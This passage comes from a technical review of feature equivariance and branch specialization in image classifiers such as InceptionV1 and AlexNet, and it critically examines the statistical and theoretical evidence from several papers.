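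Limited capacity may also increase equivariance. Bruintjes and colleagues suspected that a small network has to represent images more efficiently and will therefore learn more equivariant features. They trained a 40-layer residual network at its normal width and with two, four and eight times as many channels. The hidden layers of wider networks had lower equivariance scores for shifts, although the final layers were equally invariant. The result is more convincing because the best match between channels should improve by chance as a layer gets more channels, which would raise the scores of wider networks.

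Bruintjes and colleagues take this as a sign that equivariant features arise from a need to compress. Extending that explanation to rotated copies is a large step, because the experiment measured only shifts. Rotated copies also do not obviously save anything in an ordinary network, where each copy has its own weights, unlike in a group convolution.

Gruver and colleagues used the Lie derivative to measure the equivariance error of 410 classifiers, and found that the larger models in a family had smaller errors. This seems to contradict the finding on width, but they measured the network's output under tiny shifts, whereas Bruintjes and colleagues measured hidden layers under shifts of whole pixels. A wide network's hidden layers can be less equivariant while its output remains stable. Gruver and colleagues also found that more training data and better training methods reduced the error,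 often by more than an architectural fix for aliasing did. One of the better methods relied partly on CutMix, which has no obvious connection with equivariance.

The distinction between hidden layers and output also explains most of the disagreement about transformers. In the hidden layers, Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer scored lower than the convolutional networks for both shifts and rotations. At the output, Gruver and colleagues found no significant difference between transformers and convolutional networks of the same accuracy. In the six models that Bruintjes and colleagues tested, the rotation scores also reversed after the final pooling: Vision Transformer scored highest, and the two networks with the highest scores in their hidden layers scored lowest.

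A transformer can rival networks designed for rotation. Gruver and colleagues took a transformer pretrained on a large set of photographs and trained it further on randomly rotated digits. Its error was 1.14%, compared with 2.28% for Cohen and Welling's network and 0.68% for the best equivariant design in the comparison. However, learned equivariance is less reliable away from the training data. All types of model were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less equivariant on medical images.

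Among the 410 classifiers, those with smaller equivariance errors for shifts were clearly more accurate. In the six models of Bruintjes and colleagues, accuracy also correlated with equivariance to shifts, weakly in the early and middle layers and almost perfectly in the final one. For rotation, they found little correlation before the final pooling. Neither comparison shows that equivariance makes a network more accurate, because the trained models differ in many other ways and a better training method could have improved both independently.

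### What augmentation guarantees

The strongest guarantee so far is for the average prediction of many networks that differ only in their random starting weights. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) prove that this average is exactly equivariant if the networks are infinitely wide and train on every transformed version of every training image, and if the average runs over all possible starting weights. The result holds throughout training and for any input, including images unlike the training data.

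The result is plausible because random starting weights favour no orientation, so a network and its rotated counterpart are equally likely. Training on all rotations keeps them equally likely, and averaging their outputs cancels their orientation preferences. Gerken and Kessel's formal proof uses the neural tangent kernel, a function that exactly describes the training of infinitely wide networks. They also bound the error for a finite number of networks, and in experiments even small ensembles were close to equivariant.

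Augmentation can make predictions symmetric when averaged over networks, even if no individual network is equivariant or contains a family of transformed copies of a feature. The guarantees for a single network are weaker. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) reports that a trained model can become equivariant if augmentation is combined with regularization, an extra term that steers training towards certain solutions.

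### When symmetric behaviour requires symmetric layers

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that, under one condition, if a single trained network's output is equivariant, its layers must be equivariant too.

The condition is identifiability. Reordering the units of a layer, and the next layer's weights to match, never changes the network's output. A network is identifiable if all other weights that compute the same function differ from its own only by changes of this type.

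A network with one hidden layer shows how the argument works. Let it compute f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is a function such as ReLU that acts on each unit separately, and let M be the operation that mirrors an image. If mirroring never affects the output, then

W₂σ(W₁Mx) = W₂σ(W₁x)

for every image x. The weights W₁M and W₂ therefore compute the same function as W₁ and W₂. By identifiability, they can differ only by a reordering P of the hidden units, so

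W₁M = PW₁ and W₂ = W₂P⁻¹.

Each row of W₁ contains the weights of one unit. The first equation means that mirroring all the rows gives the same rows in a different order, so every unit either has symmetric weights or has a mirror-image partner. The second equation means that both partners have the same weights to the output. This is the weight rule behind equivariant circuits, derived here only from the network's behaviour.

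Real networks often contain inactive or duplicate units, which allow further changes without any effect. Shahverdi and colleagues therefore require only that the smaller network without such units be identifiable. Mathematicians have proved this for several activation functions, including the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), and it remains a conjecture for a broad class of others. Deep ReLU networks have only partial results. The theory also does not yet cover skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged.

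A ReLU network can be equivariant as a whole even when its hidden layers are not. Because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, a pair of units can pass a value through a layer unchanged. Suppose a network has to reproduce two pixels, a and b, and mirroring swaps them. It can compute u = a + 2b and v = a − b, pass both through such pairs, and recover a = (u + 2v)/3 and b = (u − v)/3. The whole network is then perfectly equivariant, but no hidden unit computes b + 2a, the mirror image of u.

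Shahverdi and colleagues found traces of this in small, fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. During the second half of training, the loss included an extra term that favored consistent treatment of mirrored images. With tanh as the first activation function, the 64 first-layer filters were largely symmetric or had mirrored partners, sometimes with the sign reversed, which tanh permits. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that satisfies the same identity, many filters instead came in pairs of opposite sign.

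They then fitted a linear map to predict how each layer responds to a mirrored image, and measured its relative error. In networks that reproduce their input, the error after the first activation function was 0.029 with tanh and 0.40 with GELU. After the next linear layer, where pairs of opposite sign can recombine, the GELU error fell to 0.11. These networks illustrate the theorem, but they did not learn the symmetry unaided, because the extra term encouraged it.

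Bökman and Kahl (2023) had already studied the ReLU case in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*. Their simplest example of an equivariant network without equivariant layers is one whose output is always zero. Swapping its inputs doesn't change the output, so the network is invariant whatever the weights of its first layer. The example has some practical relevance, because units that never respond are common in ReLU networks. Bökman and Kahl did not find exact conditions under which an equivariant ReLU network has equivariant layers.

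The theorem is at most suggestive for InceptionV1, because the network uses ReLU and its output is only approximately symmetric. Even if the identifiability conjecture holds, the theorem could help explain only symmetries of the whole network. Mirroring is a plausible candidate, since a mirrored dog is still a dog of the same breed. The theorem would lead us to expect flipped pairs, such as the left-facing and right-facing dog heads, but it would not explain how training produces them.

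Rotation is different because most objects in ImageNet have a usual orientation. Treating a photograph turned by 36 degrees like the original would therefore help a classifier little, and the theorem gives no reason to expect ten curve detectors. They more likely arise because edges and curves occur at every angle in the small patches that early units cover. The experiment with upright digits supports this explanation, but it is still a conjecture. Training a network on images whose edges run in only a few directions would test it directly, by showing whether the rotated copies for the other directions fail to appear.

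## Do branches of a network specialize, and how strong is the evidence?

Branch specialization concerns where features are located in a layer, while equivariance describes how they relate to one another. In a layer without branches, the order of units is arbitrary, so a curve detector is as likely to become unit 5 as unit 300. In branched layers, however, Voss and colleagues often found features of one type clustered in one branch.

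### The two halves of AlexNet

The earliest example that Voss and colleagues know of comes from AlexNet, the network introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on two graphics processors because it did not fit into the 3 gigabytes of memory on one. They put half of the units on each processor and let the processors exchange data only at certain layers. The first two layers form two branches, because second-layer units take input only from first-layer units on their own processor. Units in the third layer take input from both processors.

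The first layer has 96 units, 48 on each processor. Each unit's kernel has three 11x11 grids of weights, for red, green and blue, which show whether the unit responds to colour. A unit whose three grids are equal responds only to brightness, while one whose red grid is positive where the other two are negative responds to red against cyan. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the kernels on one processor were "largely color-agnostic" and those on the other "largely color-specific". Voss and colleagues describe the colour-agnostic kernels as black-and-white Gabor filters and the colour-specific ones as detectors for coarse patterns of colour. Using feature visualization, they found that the division continues in the second layer.

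Neither paper counts the exceptions implied by the word "largely". Krizhevsky and colleagues don't say how many times they trained the network, but they report that the split occurred in every run, regardless of the random starting weights, and that only which group ended up on which processor varied. This repetition is better evidence than a precise count from one network would be, because the categories were fixed after the first run and any later run could have failed to show the split.

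Specialization is less clear in AlexNet's later layers. Units in the fourth and fifth layers again take input only from units on the same processor, so the third to fifth layers form a second pair of branches. Voss and colleagues found no overall division between these branches, but they did find dozens of small clusters of similar units, each confined to one branch. They concede that this pattern could be noise.

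Small clusters of similar units are weak evidence of specialization when the branches are equal in size. The chance that five similar units all end up in the same half of a layer is about 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16, so two or three of every forty such clusters would be undivided by chance. The chance that all five end up in a particular branch with an eighth of the layer's units is only (1/8)⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. Specialization is therefore much easier to detect in small branches, and Voss and colleagues found their clearest later examples in branches that make up only a small part of a layer.

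### The counts in InceptionV1

The 5x5 branches of InceptionV1 are small in this sense. Chris Olah was the first to notice that they specialize, using software that made it easy to browse each layer's units.

In mixed3a, all nine units that detect black and white versus colour are in the 5x5 branch, which has 32 of the block's 256 units. In mixed3b, 30 units detect curves or related shapes such as double curves, circles, spirals and S-curves. All 30 are in the 5x5 branch, which has 96 of the block's 480 units. If a unit's type were unrelated to its branch, we would expect the 5x5 branches to contain about one of the nine colour units (9 × 32/256 ≈ 1.1) and six of the 30 curve units (30 × 96/480 = 6).

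To find the probability of the actual result, write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k units out of n. Nine units can occupy C(256, 9) sets of places in mixed3a, of which C(32, 9) lie entirely within the 5x5 branch. The probability is therefore

C(32, 9) / C(256, 9) = 32/256 × 31/255 × … × 24/248 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹,

or about 2.5 in a billion. Each fraction is the chance that the next unit is in the branch if all the previous ones were. For the curve-related units of mixed3b, the same calculation gives

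C(96, 30) / C(480, 30) = 96/480 × 95/479 × … × 67/451 ≈ 2 × 10⁻²³.

Voss and colleagues state only upper limits of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻²⁰, and both results are within them.

These figures measure how much of each category is in a branch, not how much of the branch that category makes up. Fewer than a third of the units in the 5x5 branch of mixed3b are related to curves. The branch also has a disproportionate number of detectors for boundaries, eyes and fur, many of which share components with the curve detectors. In mixed3a, the nine units are also a minority of the 32, although Voss and colleagues consider the branch as a whole to be specialized in colour. Calling mixed3b_5x5 a curve branch is therefore accurate only in the sense that it contains all the curve units.

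Voss and colleagues also report specialization elsewhere, but without counts. They say the 5x5 branch of mixed4a seems to specialize in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but they could not calculate a probability because they had no complete classification of that layer's units. They also describe specialization in very deep residual networks such as ResNet-152. Each residual block adds its output to its input, so the final result is a sum of contributions from all blocks. This makes the blocks somewhat like parallel branches, although each one also builds on the blocks before it.

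### What the probabilities leave out

The calculation tests the hypothesis that each unit's placement was independent of its type and of where the other units were placed. The result is strong evidence against that hypothesis, but there are two reasons to treat the numbers with caution.

First, the researchers chose the categories after looking at the units, and with enough categories and branches, some striking coincidence is bound to turn up. Suppose Voss and colleagues would have reported any of 1,000 categories in any of the 36 branches of InceptionV1. Multiplying the probability for mixed3a by 36,000 raises it to about 9 × 10⁻⁵, which is still less than 1 in 10,000. The probability for mixed3b remains far lower after the same correction.

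Deciding which units belong in a category also takes judgement, and a researcher who has noticed the pattern might be stricter with doubtful curve detectors outside the branch than with those inside. But even if five units in other branches were wrongly left off the list, so that 30 of 35 curve-related units were in the 5x5 branch, the probability of finding at least 30 there by chance would be only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Selection may have exaggerated the pattern, but it is very unlikely to have created it.

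The second and more serious reason is that the units are not independent. The members of a family use similar inputs, and the 5x5 branch of mixed3b receives the previous block's output through only 32 reduced channels. Once those channels carry the features one curve detector uses, other curve detectors can use them too. In the extreme case, the whole family would end up in a single branch. If every unit's place were equally likely, the chance that this would be the 5x5 branch would be 96/480, or 1 in 5.

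The tiny probabilities are therefore good evidence of specialization, meaning that similar features group in the same branch. They provide almost no evidence about why the curve features formed in this branch rather than another.

### Branch or kernel size?

Curve detectors might form in the 5x5 branch because they need large kernels, in which case the isolation of the branch might matter little. A curve detector in mixed3b adds up the responses of earlier curve detectors along an arc. A 5x5 kernel covers a longer piece of that arc than a 3x3 kernel, and a 1x1 kernel covers only a single position.

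Voss and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent, have similar features and work at the same scale. They argue that if only kernel size mattered, curves should also appear in the 5x5 branch of mixed3a, and colour detectors in the 5x5 branch of mixed3b.

This shows that kernel size can't be the whole explanation, but it may still matter. The two branches also differ in width. According to the layer widths that Szegedy and colleagues list, the 5x5 branch of mixed3a has a third as many units as the 5x5 branch of mixed3b, and its input is reduced to 16 channels instead of 32. Curve detectors for many orientations need inputs for lines or edges at many angles, and 16 channels may be too few to carry them all, while a few colour signals would fit more easily. Kernel size and width together could therefore account for both specializations.

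AlexNet shows more clearly that branches can specialize without any difference in design. In the first layer, both of its branches have 48 kernels of 11x11 pixels, with the same stride and the same input image. In the second layer, both have 128 kernels of 5x5. The branches differ only in their random starting weights, so a difference in kernel size cannot have caused the split between colour and black and white. AlexNet does not show how much the large kernels contributed to the concentration of curves in InceptionV1.

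### Sixteen identical branches

Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, describe earlier observations of branch specialization as qualitative and study it in networks whose branches all have the same architecture. Each branch is a small network that runs from the input image to the final output. The results of all M branches are added:

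f(x) = v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_M(x).

The branches are summed, and order doesn't affect a sum, so the design gives no branch a special role. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, Brokman and Gilboa used 16 smaller versions of the residual network ResNet18. Each has about 80,000 weights, for a total of 1.3 million, compared with 11.2 million in the standard ResNet18.

After training, some branches contributed strongly to the scores of particular classes, while others contributed almost nothing. Branches also responded differently to images within the same class. The pictures of horses, deer and birds that branch 10 classified most confidently were mostly close-ups of heads. Branch 14 was most confident about pictures of whole bodies, including horses with riders.

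The same tendency appeared in a much simpler model, in which each branch was a single unit and the task was to fit four points on a curve. In one example, only three of 20 branches were active, meaning they responded at least a tenth as strongly as the strongest branch. Adding more branches mostly added inactive ones. Brokman and Gilboa also trained a network with nine branches to generate pictures of faces. Some branches supplied highlights, and others supplied diffuse light, hue or texture.

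Kernel size cannot explain any of these results, but they concern a different kind of division from the one in InceptionV1. In InceptionV1, branches rejoin after every block and the clusters consist of similar features. The branches in these networks stay separate until the end and mainly divide up classes and images.

The evidence for the division within classes is also partly visual. Brokman and Gilboa compared the 2% of test images on which each branch was most confident, and for horses also the top 7%. Even two networks that had learned much the same thing would rank images somewhat differently, so we should expect some contrast between the images they rank highest. Counting the close-ups in each set and comparing the counts with those for separately trained networks would show how much of the contrast is due to specialization.

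### Features that extend across branches

The unit counts assign each unit to one category. Superposition makes this unreliable, because the units that together represent a feature can be in different branches.

Gorton at first assumed that features seldom spread across branches. Small kernels need less computation than large ones, so a feature should use the smallest kernel that can capture it, and all of its units should be in the same branch. This seemed to justify training autoencoders on single branches. Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all 480 units of mixed3b and measured how much of each feature's direction lies on the 96 units of the 5x5 branch.

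The share of a feature's positive weight in the 5x5 branch ranged from nearly 0 to about 80%. The features with high shares were disproportionately curve detectors, as the unit counts would suggest. But no feature was entirely in that branch, and Gorton considers it likely that many features are spread across branches. Voss and colleagues found no curve-related units outside the 5x5 branch, so any curve feature must be partly represented by units that they did not classify as curve-related. Some of the weight outside the branch may be noise, since hundreds of tiny weights can add up to a noticeable share. If it isn't, the unit counts overstate how isolated the curve features are.

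Curves are overrepresented among the features with high shares, which supports specialization, but Gorton doesn't say how many of those features are curve detectors. The wide range of shares is not in itself evidence of specialization, because shares would also vary widely if each feature's units were scattered across branches at random. For example, a feature that depends on a single unit has a share of either 0 or 100%, depending on that unit's branch.

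Gorton also left out negative weights when computing the shares, which can make a feature look more concentrated than it is. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.8 on a unit in the 5x5 branch and −0.6 on a unit in another branch. The squares of the weights are 0.64 and 0.36, so 64% of the squared length is in the 5x5 branch. Leaving out the negative weight raises that share to 100%.

Gorton's results for two later blocks are preliminary. In mixed4e, the shares were distributed much as in mixed3b. In mixed5b, a small fraction of the features were strongly concentrated in the 5x5 branch, while most were spread more widely. Gorton left identifying the concentrated features to future work, but suggested that superposition may have hidden further cases of specialization from researchers who looked only at units.

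### Animals, poses and colours in the later blocks

Bozoukov studied this question in mixed4a to mixed4e, again with autoencoders trained on whole layers. Each autoencoder had 16 directions per unit, or 8,448 for the 528 units of mixed4d, and used 32 directions at a time. The training data were the ten largest activation vectors from each ImageNet photograph, about a billion vectors per autoencoder.

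In mixed4a, Bozoukov found complex shapes in the 5x5 branch, as Voss and colleagues had suspected. The 5x5 branches of the next four blocks contained mostly animal features. In mixed4b, these responded to animals in particular poses or positions, such as facing left or standing on the right of the picture. Mixed4c had both pose features and more general animal features, and the features in mixed4d and mixed4e responded to particular species. Colour features in mixed4d tended to be in the 1x1 branch. In this workshop paper, Bozoukov presents these as examples of a trend and does not classify all the features in any branch.

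The main numerical evidence comes from mixed4d, where the features for animal parts have shares of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 on the 5x5 branch. Bozoukov concludes that the units of this branch represent a majority of animal features. In mixed4c, Bozoukov calls one animal feature specialized because about 40% of its norm is in the 5x5 branch. But the paper does not say what share a completely unspecialized feature would have.

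That share depends on how it is calculated. The norm of a list of weights is its length, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose a feature has the same weight w on all 528 units of mixed4d, 64 of which are in the 5x5 branch. The branch then has

64w² / 528w² ≈ 0.12

of the squared norm. If the norms themselves are compared, the branch has

√(64w²) / √(528w²) = √(64/528) ≈ 0.35

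of the total. The table gives both baselines for three blocks, with the shares that Gorton reports for mixed3b and Bozoukov for the other two.

| Block | Units in the 5x5 branch | Even share of squared norm | Even share of norm | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3b | 96 of 480 | 0.20 | 0.45 | Up to about 0.8 |
| mixed4c | 64 of 512 | 0.13 | 0.35 | About 0.4, for one feature |
| mixed4d | 64 of 528 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.4 to 0.6, for animal parts |

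Bozoukov refers to the "total norm" but gives no formula, so it is unclear which measure the paper uses. Taken literally, the phrase means the norm, not its square. The shares in mixed4d would then be only 1.1 to 1.7 times the even share. They would correspond to 0.16 to 0.36 of the squared norm, so well over half of each feature would be outside the branch.

Under this reading, a share above one half is not necessarily a majority either, because the shares of the four branches add up to more than 1. For an evenly spread feature in mixed4d, the shares are 0.46 for the 1x1 branch, 0.74 for the 3x3 branch and 0.35 each for the 5x5 and pooling branches, a total of about 1.9. The feature from mixed4c would hardly be specialized, because its share is about 0.4 and the baseline is 0.35.

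If the reported shares refer to the squared norm, the evidence is much stronger. The animal-part features in mixed4d would have three to five times as much of their representation in the 5x5 branch as evenly spread features. Animal-part features with shares below 0.5 would still have most of their representation in other branches. Gorton's paper doesn't specify the measure either, but a share of 0.8 is far above both baselines for mixed3b.

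Real features are not spread evenly across units, so chance also affects how much of a feature's norm falls in each branch. Suppose a feature in mixed4d consists of 20 equally weighted units placed at random. It needs at least four units in the 5x5 branch to have more than 0.4 of its norm there, and about one in five such features would have that many. A single feature with a share just above 0.4 is therefore weak evidence of specialization. A large group of animal features that all have shares between 0.4 and 0.6 is harder to attribute to chance, provided they do not mostly rely on the same few units. The baseline also matters for the colour features, because the 1x1 branch of mixed4d has 112 units and a feature spread evenly across the layer would already have 0.46 of its norm there.

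Bozoukov also argues that branches with the same kernel size specialize in similar features from block to block. One piece of evidence is a circuit in which features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b lead to an animal-face feature in mixed4c, which leads to features for fluffy white fur and dog legs in mixed4d. Units in a 5x5 branch contribute most to each of these features. To trace the connections, Bozoukov removes the activation vector most closely related to a feature and checks which activations in the next layer change most. But every branch in a block can take input from all four branches of the previous block, so a connection between two of these features does not show that the 5x5 branches are specially linked.

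If Bozoukov is right about the similarity, the kernel-size objection becomes stronger, because the reply to it relied on adjacent 5x5 branches specializing in different things. The 5x5 branches that Bozoukov finds most alike, in mixed4b and mixed4c, also have the same design, with 64 units and an input reduced to 24 channels. The 5x5 branches of mixed3a and mixed3b differ in both respects and specialize in different things. Retraining InceptionV1 with the kernel sizes of two branches swapped would show whether the curve and animal features form in whichever branch has the larger kernels.

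## Why do branches specialize, and why in the same way each time?

In every training run, one half of AlexNet learned the colour filters and the other learned the black-and-white ones, even though the two halves had the same design. An explanation has to cover both why similar features gather in one branch and why the branches separate the same types of feature each time.

### A feedback loop during training

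*Branch Specialization* proposes that training creates a positive feedback loop. The later units of a branch take input only from the early units of the same branch. If one branch happens to start with slightly better colour filters than the other, its later units can reduce the network's error most easily by combining colours. Once they do, improving the early colour filters reduces the error more in this branch than in the other, so training improves them further there.

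In the 5x5 branch of mixed3b, the early units are the reduced channels that the curve detectors share. Each curve detector that forms adds to how much the training loss would rise if those channels stopped detecting the lines it uses.

Voss and colleagues present the loop as their intuition about how training leads to specialization, and report no experiment on it. They also suggest why specialization would work well. If a network has to consist of pieces that exchange little information, it makes sense to keep similar features in the same piece, because they probably need to share more.

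Bozoukov asks whether the loop could also extend from one Inception block to the next, noting that the features of the 5x5 branches in mixed4b and mixed4c form similar rings on a UMAP plot. But Bozoukov studied an already trained network and did not vary its training. The loop also depends on restricted access, which ends where a block's branches rejoin.

### One error for all branches

The mathematics is simplest when a network adds up the outputs of its branches, f = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_M, as in the networks of Brokman and Gilboa. Let w be a weight in branch k, and let the network have a single output. By the chain rule, the loss L changes with w at the rate

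∂L/∂w = (∂v_k/∂w) × (dL/df).

The first factor depends only on the weight's own branch, and the second is the same for all branches. For a squared error ½(f − y)² with target y, the second factor is f − y. If the target for an image is 1 and all branches output 0, this factor is −1. If one branch outputs 0.9 and the others still output 0, it is −0.1, so training changes the other branches only a tenth as much for this image. This helps explain why some branches in these networks stay silent.

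Brokman and Gilboa also examined the second derivatives of the loss, which measure how changing one weight alters the gradient for another. For weights in two different branches and a squared error, the second derivative for an image is (∂v_k/∂w_k) × (∂v_l/∂w_l), which is zero unless both branches are sensitive to that image. In their 16-branch classifier, the second derivatives for pairs of first-layer weights in different branches were close to zero after training. They conjecture that this independence lets each branch settle on its own part of the task. But specialization could equally have caused the near-zero values, because we would expect them once the branches respond to different images.

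### Why depth concentrates a feature in one pathway

*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, 2022) gives a precise account of the competition between branches in networks without ReLU, where each layer only multiplies its input by weights. Such a linear network could not classify photographs well, but its training is simple enough to calculate.

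The main tool Shi and colleagues use is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern consists of a vector for the rows, a vector for the columns and a strength called the singular value. They decompose the table of correlations between inputs and desired outputs, and treat each pattern as one feature to learn. In very wide networks the features barely affect one another during training, so we can follow a single feature of strength 1.

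Suppose two pathways each have L layers. For this feature, every layer has weight a in the first pathway and b in the second, so the pathways contribute a^L and b^L to the output. The remaining error is e = 1 − a^L − b^L. With very small training steps, a weight changes in proportion to the error and to the product of the other weights in its pathway. So a grows at the rate e·a^(L−1), and b at the rate e·b^(L−1). The larger a pathway's weights already are, the faster they grow, which is a simple feedback loop.

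If the starting weights are a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, then with two layers a grows twice as fast as b, their ratio stays at 2, and the final contributions are 0.8 and 0.2. With three layers, a at first grows four times as fast as b. In this case 1/b − 1/a stays at its starting value of 5, and the final contributions are about 0.995 and 0.005.

Shi and colleagues found the same trend in simulations with two pathways and 1,000 units per layer. With two weight matrices per pathway, the pathways shared the features roughly evenly. With three or four, the division was uneven, and with seven, the strongest features were concentrated in one pathway or the other. Networks with ReLU or tanh behaved similarly. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, the pathways start equal and share every feature evenly, so the concentration comes from small random differences at the start.

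This explains why one pathway ends up with a feature, but not why similar features end up together. Shi and colleagues note that their result does not imply that different features prefer different pathways, and the pathways that the strongest features ended up in varied between runs. If AlexNet's colour filters were independent features of this kind, each would be about as likely to land in one half as in the other. The loop that Voss and colleagues propose requires features that rely on the same early units, and the calculation does not include such features.

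*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) comes closer. It studies linear networks with gates that control which pathways are active. According to a later summary by Kim and Lee, a pathway in these networks can dominate because it is shallower or because of shared representations, not only because its starting weights happened to favor it. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) examines how starting weights affect specialization. It also calculates when each of two linear pathways learning one task together escapes its starting state and when it reaches its target.

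### Large training steps can undo the concentration

These calculations mostly assume very small training steps. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that large steps can reverse the result.

The reason is the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum with curvature λ, a training step of size η changes the distance u from the minimum to (1 − ηλ)u. If ηλ is greater than 2, every step overshoots by more than the last, so training cannot settle there. For a feature of strength 1, divided among pathways with contributions σ₁, σ₂ and so on, Kim and Lee give the curvature as

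λ = L (σ₁^(2−2/L) + σ₂^(2−2/L) + …).

With 20 layers and two pathways, this is 20 if one pathway carries the whole feature and about 10.7 if each carries half. A step size between 2/20 = 0.1 and 2/10.7 ≈ 0.19 is therefore too large for the one-sided solution but small enough for the even one.

In their simulations, training with such steps has two phases. The feature first concentrates in one pathway, as it does with small steps. The curvature then rises above 2/η, the error starts to oscillate, and the oscillations move part of the feature to the other pathway until the curvature falls back to 2/η. At intermediate step sizes, the feature ends up divided unevenly between the pathways. If the steps are too large, the dominant pathway's contribution can jump past zero during the first phase, and the redistribution fails.

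A small three-layer tanh network with two pathways behaved in the same way, as did networks with pathways of different depths. In those, small steps favoured the shallower pathway, and large steps spread the feature over both.

AlexNet's colour split and the branches Brokman and Gilboa studied nevertheless persisted through ordinary training. The step sizes used in training may have been below the relevant limit, or convolutional networks may not follow the linear theory closely enough. Kim and Lee did not test convolutional networks, but their result makes step size a possible influence on specialization. Retraining AlexNet with several step sizes would test whether the colour split weakens at any of them.

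### Colour again and again

Voss and colleagues report that the split between colour and black and white appears whenever they retrain AlexNet. They report the same split when they train other architectures with the first few layers divided into two branches, and when they train these models on Places instead of ImageNet. They do not name the other architectures or say how many networks they trained. They mention anecdotally that branches for curves seem to be common, although mixed3b_5x5 is the only one they have studied in detail.

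So the split does not depend on a particular set of class labels or on the rest of AlexNet's design. It may still depend on the images, since both datasets contain natural photographs.

Voss and colleagues suggest that the branches expose a division already present in ordinary networks. The first layer of an unbranched network also learns Gabor filters and colour features, and presumably similar weights connect them to the next layer. If colour units mostly connect to one set of later units and black-and-white units to another, splitting the layer in two makes that division visible. The network loses little from the split because few strong connections cross the division.

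### The singular-vector test

The first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1 have no branches, which makes them suitable for a test. The second layer uses 1x1 kernels, so the weights between the two form a 64x64 matrix. Voss and colleagues applied SVD to the absolute values of these weights, because inhibitory weights are connections just as excitatory ones are.

A smaller table of absolute weights shows what to expect. It has four early and four later units, half for colour and half for black and white. The weights are 0.9 within a group and 0.1 between groups.

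| | From colour 1 | From colour 2 | From b/w 1 | From b/w 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To colour 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| To colour 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| To b/w 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| To b/w 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Multiplying the table by the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (2, 2, 2, 2), so this uniform vector has a singular value of 2.0. Multiplying it by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives (1.6, 1.6, −1.6, −1.6), so the vector that separates the groups has a singular value of 1.6. The other two singular values are zero. The largest pattern therefore contains only the average connection strength, and the division between the groups is the second-largest pattern.

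Something similar happens in every table without negative numbers, because the entries of its first singular vector never need to have different signs. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 from each entry removes the uniform pattern. The entries become 0.4 and −0.4, and the vector that separates the groups becomes the first, still with a singular value of 1.6.

In InceptionV1, the first singular vector separated colour from black and white, and the second seemed to separate fine patterns from coarse ones. The result was similar for a version trained on Places365. Voss and colleagues put a question mark after both labels in their plots. They do not say whether they subtracted a mean, but the article's credits list the experiment as "weight PCA", and principal component analysis (PCA) normally includes this step. Subtracting a mean would explain why colour came first.

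Without it, the first vector could still separate the two types by the size of its entries, but that might only reflect the overall strength of the units' connections. If each colour unit had a weight of 0.9 to every later unit, and each black-and-white unit a weight of 0.1, the first vector for the early layer would be proportional to (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1), even though all early units connect to the same later units. Scaling each unit's weights to the same total before the SVD would rule this out. The article also gives no comparison with an untrained network, and the test covers only one pair of layers. The test therefore supports the hypothesis for colour but not for the curves of mixed3b.

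### Four branches instead of two

The second singular vector led Voss and colleagues to a prediction: with more than two branches, the first layer should also divide by frequency, meaning how fine a pattern is. They built a small ImageNet classifier whose first layer has four branches and whose other layers roughly follow InceptionV1. After training, the branches contained

- high-frequency features in black and white;
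- medium-frequency features, mostly in black and white;
- medium-frequency features in colour;
- low-frequency features in colour.

The agreement is informative because the prediction came from a network without branches in these layers. But part of it was expected. AlexNet's colour filters already had lower frequencies than its black-and-white ones, so any division by colour also partly divides the filters by frequency. The new evidence is that the two black-and-white branches differ in frequency from each other, as do the two colour branches. Voss and colleagues say only that the prediction "seems like it may be true", and they show a single network.

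### Do ordinary networks contain modules?

Voss and colleagues compare their hypothesis to research on modules, which are groups of units connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest of the network. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) searched for modules using only the absolute values of the weights. For each group, they divided the weight of the connections leaving the group by the total weight of its units' connections, then added up these fractions. The sum is called the n-cut, and a low n-cut means the network separates well into groups.

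In the small table, the two early and two later colour units form one group. Each unit's connection weights add up to 2.0, so the group's total is 8.0. Eight connections of 0.1 cross to the other group, so the fraction of the group's weight that crosses is 0.8 / 8.0 = 0.1. The other group has the same fraction, and adding the two gives an n-cut of 0.2. If all weights were 0.5, the same division would have an n-cut of 1.

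Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups and compared its n-cut with the n-cuts of copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Six ImageNet classifiers (VGG-16, VGG-19, three residual networks and Inception-V3) separated better than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Inception-V3 has branches by design, so the VGG networks are better evidence of hidden structure. VGG networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 typically separated no better than their shuffled copies, unless the training combined dropout, which randomly switches off units, with pruning, which removes weak weights.

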